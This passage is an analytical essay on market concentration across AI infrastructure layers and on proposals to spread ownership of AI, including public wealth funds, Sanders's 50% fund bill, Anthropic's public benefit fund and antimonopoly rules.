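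AI chips also wear out sooner than power plants. Power plants of the 1920s lasted 40 or 50 years, so other people could use them long after the first investors had lost their money. Kshirsagar gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years, which would leave little for a newcomer to buy cheaply after a crash. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since the big cloud companies have generally assumed five or six years in their accounts, but even six years is much shorter than the life of a power plant.

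Kshirsagar's point about prices is the weakest of his three. AI companies mostly charge by volume, as utilities did, and they can't charge a law firm more than a bakery for the same work if the firm can switch to another model. Competition does less to prevent the other two dangers. Even if a customer can choose among five suppliers, all five may watch what she builds and be ready to copy it. Kshirsagar himself thinks open-weight models are the best hope of spreading the gains, because a business can run one without sending its data to the model's developer.

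### How far behind the followers are

The leading AI model now changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that a new model has taken first place 17 times since February 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The median model held first place for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles the index, found that no later model had led for a third as long. These figures count models rather than companies, so they include cases where a developer's new model overtook its own earlier one.

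The lag of open-weight models is better evidence of whether users can leave closed models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap in ability about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag seems longer for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, gives six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for judging from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

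These tests may understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost half. If the same is true of Epoch's index, the lag is closer to eight months than to four. The private tests may overstate the gap, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and some hosts run them badly.

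An open-weight model eight months behind the best models is still good enough for a lot of work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A software company that fell out with Anthropic could therefore switch to one of them and stay in business, with some loss of quality.

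This protection relies on a fairly small number of developers who choose to give their models away. GLM and Kimi both come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI found that every model to reach the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, or if Western governments banned their use, the gap between open models and the frontier could grow quickly. People could keep using models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind each month.

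### Chips and clouds

A business that switches to an open-weight model still needs hardware to run it on. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year, so individuals can run capable models on their own machines. A bank or hospital with thousands of users would need far more computing, and would probably rent it.

Goldstein and Salib accept that the layers supplying this computing are much more concentrated than models. Nvidia supplies more than half of the chips in AI data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). But Google designs its own chips with Broadcom, and AMD has signed deals worth billions of dollars with AI developers. Goldstein and Salib cite Google's chips as an example of a company making another layer more competitive by expanding into it.

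However, customers who switch from Nvidia to another chip designer may still be waiting for the same factories. Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their most advanced chips, and LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes TSMC as a monopoly.

In cloud computing, three companies compete for new business. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had about 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. A newcomer would struggle to match their data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. That is roughly 1,500 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. New AI developers can rent computing power instead of building data centres,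 but they then depend on companies that sell rival models. The LPE Project piece warns that a cloud company could favour its own models over its customers' models.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider in a year. It blamed technical differences between the clouds and the fees that providers charge customers to move their data out, and said Microsoft's licensing terms put rival clouds at a disadvantage. Some customers may have stayed because they were satisfied, so the figure doesn't show that the rest were trapped. Still, the number of competitors can be a misleading measure of competition. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British market for cloud infrastructure, but with so few customers switching, neither had much reason to fear losing the ones it already had.

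The authority's inquiry recommended investigating both companies under newer powers, which could lead to binding rules on how they treat customers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened inquiries into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds are important enough gateways to fall under the EU's Digital Markets Act, aiming to finish within about a year. From January 2027, another EU law, the Data Act, generally bans charges for switching cloud providers. If customers still don't switch after that, fees were probably not the main obstacle.

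### When one company buys the way round another

Hugging Face is a website where developers download open-weight models. It hosts more than three million of them, and over 200,000 companies use it. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. If the sale goes through, developers who use open-weight models to avoid relying on the big AI developers would be downloading them from a site owned by the leading chip company.

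Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that developers won't need Nvidia chips to use Hugging Face, and that the site will carry models from every developer. According to The Indian Express, commenters on social media pointed out that Nvidia could still make models run fastest on its own chips. Customers could then leave Nvidia at any time, but their models would run more slowly.

The US Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Nvidia expects to complete in the first half of 2027. The department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that the department has also explored whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips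 to customers who bought its networking equipment. That would be using one layer to win another. The inquiry isn't proof of wrongdoing and may end without a case.

The danger from this deal looks moderate. Anyone can copy an open-weight model to another site, so Nvidia couldn't withdraw models people already have. But it would have more influence over which new models developers notice and which chips they find easiest to use.

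Mergers can also cut customers off from a supplier. After SpaceX bought the maker of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor with models from November 2026. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI said it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would keep to its contract. Cursor could turn to other developers' models, so competition protected it to some extent, but its users still lost a choice because of a dispute they had no part in.

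### Payments and marketplaces

Several groups have published protocols, or shared technical rules, for purchases by agents. They overlap, but each was designed for a somewhat different job:

| Protocol | Who launched it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ACP (Agentic Commerce Protocol) | OpenAI and Stripe | Lets an agent complete a shop's checkout |
| UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol) | Google, with Shopify and other retailers | Connects agents and shops from product search to checkout |
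| AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) | Google | Records what the user authorised the agent to buy |
| x402 | Coinbase | Lets a website quote a price and an agent pay it at once, usually in digital dollars |

A shop can support more than one of these protocols, so it can easily drop any of them, though that doesn't settle who governs an open protocol. Having several protocols doesn't give the shop a similar choice of payment networks, because an order placed through ACP or UCP will usually be charged to a card and handled by Visa or Mastercard. x402 can avoid the card networks, but it suits small payments for data or computing time better than a family's groceries. Mastercard's chief executive has said that agent purchases are not yet significant, so it is too early to tell from transaction volumes which protocol will win, or whether any of them will weaken the card networks.

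Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity may decide whether American shoppers can use an outside AI agent in an online marketplace whose owner objects. When Amazon sued in November 2025, Perplexity suggested that the motive was commercial, saying that AI agents don't see Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

An appeals court lifted Amazon's temporary ban on Perplexity's AI shopping agent. The court treated the agent as a tool rather than a person, so it considered the shopper to be the one using Amazon's computers (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon's claim under California's anti-hacking law failed for the same reason as its federal one. The judges also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon,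 Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

After the ruling, Amazon can still keep agents out by writing rules for shoppers into its terms of service or by blocking agents technically, as it did with Meta's Muse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon has also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Eslinger reported that the claims about iPhones and iPads survived, so a shopper might end up with the right to use her agent on a laptop but not on her iPhone.

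Even if Amazon beats its competitors, most shoppers can buy the same groceries elsewhere. Sellers are in a weaker position. A small company that gets 80% of its orders through Amazon can't simply switch to another marketplace, because some of its customers won't follow.

### Which layers users can leave

Antitrust authorities often define a market by asking whether a price increase of about 5% would drive away enough customers to make the increase unprofitable. The same question is a useful test of whether a layer is contestable, meaning that customers could leave quickly enough to restrain its controller. On the evidence from 2026, models and agent interfaces are contestable, though interfaces may not stay that way for long. Advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing and card payments probably aren't contestable, and marketplaces are contestable for shoppers but not for many sellers.

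| Layer | Can users leave now? | What would change this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Slowly, and seldom from TSMC | Large AI developers run mostly on chips from other designers and factories |
| Cloud computing | Yes in principle, but few do | Many more customers switch once European fees end |
| Models | Yes, with some loss of quality | Open-weight models fall more than a year behind, or their main developers stop publishing |
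| Agent interface | Yes, while agents know little about their users | Users find that they can't take their agent's memory and standing orders with them |
| Card payments | Shops mostly can't | Shops can refuse cards without losing many sales |
| Marketplaces | Shoppers can, many sellers can't | Sellers can reach the same buyers through outside agents |

The judgement about models also assumes that rivals can lag by several months and still offer an adequate substitute. That could change if AI began to speed up its own development, because a leader might then gain more in four months than it now gains in two years. A developer could also keep its best model for its own use. Customers could still choose among the models on sale, but their supplier would be competing against them with a better one.

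## The case for spreading ownership widely

Competition can make AI cheap, but a bookkeeper who has lost her job to it still needs an income. Supporters of distributed ownership want her to own part of the AI that replaced her. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, as machines take over production, most new wealth will go to those who "own the robots", so more people should own them.

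Three arguments support spreading ownership widely. A government can withdraw a benefit more easily than it can take away property. When workers can no longer strike, owners can still vote on what a company does or withhold what they own. And if many people own capital, the very rich have less power over everyone else, including people who own nothing. These arguments call for different schemes. For example, a public fund that sent everyone a cheque might give people a steady income but no say in how companies use their AI.

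### From Meade to universal basic capital

The British economist James Meade set out much of the case for spreading ownership in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He feared that automated factories would make their owners very rich while employing few people, leaving other workers to compete for badly paid work such as domestic service. He favoured a "property-owning democracy", in which taxes on large inheritances and other measures would spread wealth until most people lived partly on wages and partly on income from property.

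The philosopher John Rawls adopted the phrase "property-owning democracy". As Huang and Manning explain in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, he wanted capital and education spread widely enough that all citizens could "manage their own affairs". A welfare state tops up low incomes but can leave most wealth, and the political influence it buys, with a few families. Rawls thought a liberal form of socialism could also be just, so Huang and Manning overstate his view when they write that he ranked property-owning democracy above every other system he considered. He insisted that no small group should control the economy, whether or not citizens held shares of their own.

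Nicolas Berggruen, an investor, and Nathan Gardels, who edits Noema, argued for universal basic capital in their book *Renovating Democracy* (2019). They called the approach "pre-distribution" because people would receive assets before the market produced unequal incomes, rather than taxes and benefits afterward. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reported that Vice President Vance said President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash.

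Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the word more broadly. They would also give people skills, reliable electricity and access to computing. Their main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which helped American veterans pay for college, buy homes and start businesses. It is an imperfect guide to an AI economy, because a veteran's degree was valuable when employers wanted educated workers, and AI may reduce that demand. The homes are a closer parallel, since a family can benefit from owning a house even if no one wants to hire its members.

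### Income that is harder to take away

A legislature can cut a benefit in an ordinary budget vote. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that people who pay into Social Security don't acquire a property right in their pensions. The Court let the government stop paying a man who had been deported because he had once belonged to the Communist Party. If he had owned shares worth as much, the government could not simply have stopped his dividends, and the Constitution would have required it to pay him for any shares it took for public use.

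Large owners may also help protect small owners' income from the government. Suppose a family receives $12,000 a year from the state. If the government needs to save money, it can cut the payment to $8,000, and only families like this one will object. If the $12,000 comes from dividends instead, the government would have to tax dividends, and pension funds and billionaires would join the family in opposing the tax. This protection disappears if citizens hold a special kind of share that the government can tax separately.

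Huang and Manning worry most about timing. They argue that by the time mass unemployment persuades voters to tax AI companies heavily, the companies may be powerful enough to avoid the tax and citizens too weak to insist on it. A company can also move abroad to escape a tax, but Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that its shareholders would still receive their dividends wherever it went.

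Property is not always a steadier source of income, though, because directors can cut dividends and companies can go bankrupt. Futurism complains that a public fund proposed by OpenAI would tie people's wellbeing to the booms and busts of the technology industry. A fund that also owned farms, railways and hospitals would reduce this risk, but the payments would still vary.

Trammell and Ho, who both work at Epoch AI, also doubt that state transfers are as fragile as this argument assumes. Nearly every developed country pays large sums to people whose labour employers don't value much, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Trammell and Ho attribute this partly to the way citizens enforce taxes on one another. If one rich citizen cheats, the others' taxes fund a legal system that makes him contribute. The others keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they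 stopped. This arrangement doesn't depend on the recipients being useful workers, so it could last indefinitely.

Pensioners are weak evidence that governments will keep supporting people whose labour they don't need. They vote in large numbers, most of them used to work, and today's workers expect to need pensions too. Disabled and destitute people have much less influence, so government support for them is stronger evidence, even though the payments are often small. But in the countries that provide this support, most working-age adults have jobs. The nearest examples of states that don't depend on their citizens' labour may be the Gulf monarchies, which live largely off oil and gas. Several of them pay their citizens generously but allow them little political power. Government payments may therefore survive automation while leaving people with little influence over anything else.

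### A substitute for the strike

According to a common explanation that Trammell and Ho summarise, workers gained political power partly because crowded cities and widespread literacy made strikes easier to organise. If robots did all the work, people would need something other than their labour to withhold.

Voting shares are an obvious candidate, but they usually give a minority less leverage than a strike does. If 30% of train drivers stop work, many trains stop running. If shareholders with 30% of the votes oppose a decision, they usually lose and the company carries on as before, because whoever holds a majority of the shares normally has control.

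Trammell and Ho imagine a closer substitute, in which each citizen owns particular machines or buildings, fitted with a device that lets the owner redirect them, shut them down or even destroy them. Suppose 10,000 robots make all the deliveries in a city of 10,000 households. If each household owns one share in the company that runs the fleet, 3,000 angry households can vote against the directors, but if they lose, the deliveries continue. If each household instead owns one robot and can switch it off, the same 3,000 can stop up to 30% of deliveries. A household whose robot earns $40 a day gives up that income while it takes part, much as a striker gives up wages.

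This power has limits like those of a strike. If the city had 3,000 spare robots under someone else's control, switching off the others would achieve nothing. Poor households might need the $40 too badly to hold out. The switches also create new dangers, since a hacker who got into them could stop food and medicine from reaching anyone. Trammell and Ho admit that their scheme "might sound cartoonish" and that, done badly, it would put critical infrastructure at immense risk. They use it to illustrate how far control could go.

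A milder version might give people computing power instead of switches. Huang and Manning suggest treating computing as a public utility, with a basic allocation for every citizen and organisation. The bookkeeper could use hers to run an open-weight model that worked for her, or lend the allocation to a group with the same complaint. She would depend less on the big AI developers, although the data-centre operator could still cut her off unless the law prevented it.

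### Protection for people who own nothing

Wide ownership might also protect people who own no capital. Trammell and Ho describe concentrated control of capital as a possible negative externality, a harm to people outside a transaction. In an economy of self-replicating drones, they write, the richest people might easily turn their wealth into undue political influence. They compare this with the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect even the neighbours of gun owners from an oppressive state.

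Some schemes would stop people from selling their shares, partly to prevent one investor from buying control. Suppose one million citizens each own one share in an electricity company, worth $1,000, and an investor offers $1,200 a share. Each citizen knows that her one share is very unlikely to decide who controls the company, so she may as well take the extra $200. If 500,001 of them sell, the investor gains control. Everyone in the country then depends on him for electricity, including the people who refused to sell and those who never had a share. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop someone from selling her share to pay for an operation.

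Giving small stakes to millions of people does little to limit the power of the rich unless it also reduces the largest stakes. Suppose a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares. If the company issues another 100 shares to the public, her stake falls from 20% to 10%. If it issues just enough for the public to own 5%, she keeps 19%. If she instead sells shares to the government at the market price, she gives up votes but keeps her fortune, which she can spend on lobbying or buying another company.

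### How much control each scheme gives

Trammell and Ho set aside how a government would raise the money, and order the main schemes by how much control over capital each would give citizens.

Philanthropy gives people who don't own the robots the least security. The owners would make an annual payment to everyone else. Each owner would keep contributing because the others made it a condition of working together. A shock or a new bargain among the owners could end the payments. Trammell and Ho say that, as far as they know, nobody proposes relying on philanthropy.

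Under a universal basic income, the state sends everyone cash, and citizens can influence companies only by electing politicians who can tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state a shareholder's powers, which the state can use even if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens hold the shares themselves, so they receive the dividends and vote without the state as an intermediary. Citizens have the most control when they own machines that they can switch off.

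Trammell and Ho caution that control has more than one dimension. A democratic government with a large stake might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders who rarely vote. But their claim that any sovereign wealth fund or universal basic capital gives more control than a basic income is too strong. If the shares carry no votes and citizens can't sell them, people receive income from the company but have no influence over it. A person with a basic income could at least use some of it to buy voting shares.

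Apart from the harm that concentrated ownership could do to others, Trammell and Ho give two possible reasons for the state to provide capital instead of handing out cash and letting people buy their own. One is that people who are used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. The other is economies of scale. Some private companies accept money only from large investors, and a public fund could vote on behalf of millions of people who have no time to study company reports. The state might also be able to fit shut-off devices more cheaply than individual owners could.

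The two reasons favour different designs. If people save too little, a locked personal account would fix that and let them keep their own votes. Economies of scale favour a single fund, in which officials vote for everyone. Trammell and Ho don't say which reason should take priority.

### The proposals from OpenAI and its chief executive

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. The paper calls its policy ideas "early and exploratory". According to a passage quoted by Futurism, governments and AI companies would decide together how to provide the initial money. The fund could invest in AI developers and in companies that use their products, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder notes that the paper names OpenAI among the companies that might capture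 most of the gains. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to the full set of proposals and was still choosing which researchers to fund.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a wealth fund that would receive 5% of OpenAI and pay dividends to the government and citizens, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post that draws on a Financial Times report. Altman wants every leading AI company to contribute in the same way.

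A 5% stake in even a very large company is small when divided among all Americans. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the stake comes to about $147 for each of 340 million people. A fund that held the stake and paid out 5% of its value each year would send each person about $7 a year. If the fund held the same stake in ten companies of that size, the annual payment would be a little over $70 before tax.

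### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would make large AI companies issue enough new shares for a public trust fund to own half of each company. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment, large models or advanced robots.

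Sanders argues that Americans should own a piece of AI because developers trained their models on everyone's books, songs, code and conversations. In an op-ed quoted in Gioino's *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (2026), he says the companies have in effect stolen this work. Gioino also cites a disputed Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration has acquired stakes in 20 private companies. The administration has not given the proceeds to the public.

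The bill would give the fund half of every class of share, which is important in companies whose founders have extra votes. Suppose a company has 80 ordinary shares with one vote each and 20 founder's shares with ten votes each, for a total of 280 votes. If the fund received 100 new ordinary shares, it would own half the company but have only 26% of the votes. If it instead received 80 new ordinary shares and 20 new founder's shares, it would have exactly half the votes. It could then block any decision that needed a majority, but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

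Seven commissioners would cast these votes and choose the fund's representatives on company boards. The President would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial solvency, and their board representatives could pursue these goals even if that reduced profit.

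This gives the public more influence over AI companies than any other current proposal, but it does little to make individual citizens' incomes more secure. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing, but Congress would still have to pass a law to release the money. No citizen would own a share, and a later Congress could reduce the payments as it could any other benefit.

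The early payments might also be smaller than Sanders suggests. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That is correct if all the money goes to cash payments, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 a person. But payments under the bill can't require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends. The other half of the shares would earn the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Leading AI developers put their profits into research. Chip makers could pay more, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

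Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists one sponsor and no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### Anthropic's fund and shares for data

On 18 October Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the fund might give to charities, support workers affected by AI or make payments to particular groups of people. It can't spend its shares on lobbying or political donations. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that Anthropic's co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and that about half of its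 employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they donate. Anthropic says a total of about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes.

The board may add another 2% of the company's shares for each 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. In October, Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline or explained how it would measure the increases, and that stockholders still had to approve the first 5%. Suppose Anthropic became ten times as valuable as the baseline and the board approved every addition. Depending on how the increases were measured, the fund's stake could reach about 15% if each step were 50% above the previous one (five steps), or about 41% if each step were half of the original baseline (18 steps).

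Anthropic will own the fund, so the public won't hold the shares or have a legal claim to the money. The shares may not carry usable votes either, since Anthropic is a Delaware company and Delaware law generally stops companies from voting their own shares through subsidiaries. The fund is closest to philanthropy in Trammell and Ho's ordering, and they thought nobody would rely on philanthropy. Elon Musk replied to the announcement by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public". That would be closer to universal basic capital, but he didn't say who would qualify or whether they could sell.

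Shares could also go to the people whose work and data trained the models. Sanders bases his case on their contribution but would pay the whole public, because almost everyone has contributed something. A narrower scheme would pay only the contributors, perhaps after collective bargaining of the kind Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose. Someone would have to decide how much a novelist should receive compared with someone who once answered a forum question. If 500 million contributors split $50 billion of shares equally, each would get $100 worth. Dividing the shares according to how useful each contribution was would give some people much more, but it would spread ownership less widely, and anyone who had never written anything a developer used would get nothing.

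### What the proposals would deliver

| Proposal | Size | Who holds the shares | Who votes | Can the holder sell? | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not set | A public fund | Not specified | Not specified | Citizens, possibly in cash |
| Altman's plan | 5% of each leading AI company | A wealth fund | Not specified | Not specified | The government and citizens |
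| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | A Treasury trust fund | Seven commissioners | Payments can't require a sale | The public, in cash or services |
| Anthropic's fund | 5%, and more if the board agrees | A company that Anthropic owns | Probably nobody | Not disclosed | Charities or selected groups |
| Shares for training data | Depends on the bargain | Contributors, or a trust for them | Depends on the shares | Depends on the bargain | Contributors |

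Apart from shares for training data, none of these proposals would give people shares of their own. A citizen's payment would depend on Congress, a fund's managers or a company's board, so the argument that property is more secure than a benefit gives these proposals little support. OpenAI's fund might come close to individual ownership if the law gave each citizen a personal account that the government couldn't cut, but OpenAI has described the fund only in outline.

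Only Sanders's bill clearly offers a substitute for the power to strike, and commissioners would hold it instead of citizens. A citizen who thought an AI company was abusing its position could write to the commission or vote for a different president. The other funds could buy voting shares, but nobody has said how citizens would influence the votes.

Sanders's bill would also do the most to reduce the power of the very rich, because it would halve every existing owner's share of the company. Altman's plan and Anthropic's fund would hardly change who controls the companies. If OpenAI's fund spread its money across thousands of companies, a crash in AI shares would do less damage to people's incomes, but the fund would probably own too little of any one company to influence it.

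Even Sanders's bill covers only some layers of infrastructure: chips, data centres and models, but not card networks or ordinary online marketplaces. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, and the public would receive shares only in the AI business. If Amazon had to split, the public would own half of its AI data centres but none of the marketplace that small sellers depend on for orders.

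## The case against relying on ownership

Critics of distributed ownership think it would leave the public in the position of a merchant who sells through Amazon and owns $10,000 of its shares. If Amazon moves her products from the first page of results to the tenth, she might lose $200,000 of orders, and her shares won't give her the power to reverse the decision. These critics would rather restrict what those who control the infrastructure may do. Some of them also fear that shares would give the government, and perhaps the voters, a reason to like monopoly profits. A separate worry is that spreading power over AI would make the technology more dangerous.

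### Rules instead of shares

Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, borrow their remedies from the law governing railway, telephone and power companies. They prefer rules that apply in advance, because an antitrust case about past conduct may come too late to help.

One remedy is structural separation, which bars a company that controls one layer from doing business in another. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from hauling most goods in which they had an interest, so that a railway with coal mines couldn't favour its own coal. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the idea to cloud computing. A company that rents out computing power could not also sell AI models or apps, so it would have none of its own to favour.

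An open-access rule is milder because it lets the company stay in both businesses, but it requires the company to treat its rivals as it treats itself. Charging everyone the same price may not achieve this. Suppose a cloud company spends $2 on the computing behind each customer of an accounting app, and anyone who sells such an app spends another $3 per customer on support. The cloud company charges $7 for the computing, both to rivals and to its own app division. A rival's costs come to $10 a customer. The app division also records costs of $10, but $5 of that is profit for another part of the same company. The cloud company can therefore sell its app for $9 and make $4 a customer, while a rival would lose $1 a customer at that price and go out of business.

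To prevent this, a regulator would also have to cap the price of computing. Separating cloud companies from apps would remove the motive, since a cloud company without its own app gains nothing by driving app makers away. It could still overcharge them all or refuse to serve one it disliked, so Narechania and Sitaraman see the two kinds of rule as complements.

Supporters of separation expect it to be easier to enforce than equal treatment. The regulator only has to find out which businesses a company is in, whereas enforcing equal treatment requires audits, or complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. But in 1909 the Supreme Court held that the Hepburn Act let a railway carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, because owning the shares didn't give it an interest in the coal. Later rulings narrowed this loophole, but for some years a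 railway could comply with the act by moving its mines into a subsidiary.

Separation can also remove a competitor. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and develops models, and its chips are one of the few alternatives to Nvidia's. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that regulators might keep chips and clouds together and separate only the layers above. Even then, Google would have to give up either its cloud or its models.

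Narechania and Sitaraman's other proposed rules would make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. American regulators once made telephone companies connect their networks and let customers keep their numbers when they changed company. A common set of commands for calling AI models would similarly let an app maker replace one supplier's model with another's. They also suggest making competitors train a shared model while each keeps its own data, a method called federated learning. This requirement would do little for competition if Goldstein and Salib are right that user data now matters little. A company that had to share every improvement would also have less reason to make any.

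A government can also compete with the controllers. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, praise the senator's aims but think he is asking one fund to do two jobs, raising money and influencing how companies behave. They would raise the money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use. To influence companies, they would have public institutions build and run an "AI Public Option", which private companies would have to match or beat to win customers.

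Their example is Apertus, a language model built by Swiss universities and public servants on public supercomputers, using properly licensed data. They concede that its performance doesn't seriously compete with that of the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though they rate Apertus far higher for transparency and respect for copyright. A weaker public model still limits what a private company can charge, but not by much. If switching to Apertus would lose a law firm $50,000 worth of work a year, its current supplier can charge nearly $50,000 a year more than Apertus would cost and still keep the firm as a customer.

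The energy tax has a drawback too, because it would not single out monopoly profit. A data centre with a 1% margin would pay as much per unit of electricity as one with a 50% margin. A company that made most of its money from payment tolls would use little electricity and pay hardly any tax.

Defenders of ownership can reply that rules depend on the government that enforces them. A later legislature can repeal an open-access law as easily as it can cut a benefit, and a regulator may come to side with the companies it supervises. Access also doesn't replace a wage. A rule against arbitrary demotion would protect the merchant but wouldn't provide income to the bookkeeper who has lost her job, and income wouldn't protect the merchant from demotion. Sanders and Schneier themselves don't oppose public shareholding outright.

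### When the regulator is a shareholder

Sanders and Schneier object to public shareholding mainly because it ties the public interest to corporate profit. They point out that if Nvidia's value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, a public fund's stake would double too. The fund's managers would then want Nvidia to sell more chips as keenly as any private investor, and the government would be tempted to relax regulations and suppress competition. Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires are open to giving up shares because they expect to get more back in favourable policy. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* likewise suggests that a fund could insure companies that have struggled to make a profit against regulation and Chinese competition.

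However, a government that taxes profits already has an interest in them. If a company makes $100 billion and pays the full American federal rate of 21%, the Treasury collects $21 billion. A 5% stake gives the public a claim on just under $4 billion of what remains. The stake differs from the tax mainly because it covers only selected companies. The Treasury taxes Nvidia and its competitor AMD at the same rate, so it gains little if one takes customers from the other. A government with shares only in Nvidia would gain if Nvidia took customers from AMD. A fund's value also falls on the day investors hear about a strict new rule, whereas tax revenue may take years to fall.

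Sanders and Schneier say that Norway's sovereign wealth fund has not made oil companies greener by owning their shares, and that the state's dependence on the industry has held back climate policy. Norway is weak evidence about shareholding, because it also pumps oil, taxes it heavily and owns most of the country's largest oil company. It would depend on oil even if the fund owned no oil shares. The fund spreads more than $2 trillion over thousands of companies worldwide, so it has little reason to protect any one of them.

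The American government's stake in Intel is a closer test. In August 2025 Intel, a chipmaker that had fallen far behind Nvidia in AI, was still waiting for most of the grants the Biden administration had awarded it to build factories. On 7 August President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later. On 18 August, according to Intel's notes of the call, a Commerce Department lawyer told the company's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the lawyer accepted that the board could refuse but said he couldn't predict the consequences. Intel's directors recorded that they found the terms unattractive, but approved the deal two days later.

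Intel announced that the US government would receive 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion price came from awards Intel had already won, with $5.7 billion from unpaid factory grants and $3.2 billion from a defence chip programme. The government gained almost no formal control. It got no board seat or special right to information, and it promised to vote with the board, with limited exceptions. It can buy another 5% only if Intel's ownership of its chip-making business drops below 51%.

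The government also gave up some of the control it had. The deal cancelled its rights to reclaim, or share the profits from, $2.2 billion that it had already paid. According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, the $5.7 billion also no longer depended on Intel finishing construction or reaching production targets. In exchange for its conditions on how Intel used public money, the government received shares that it mostly can't vote as it likes.

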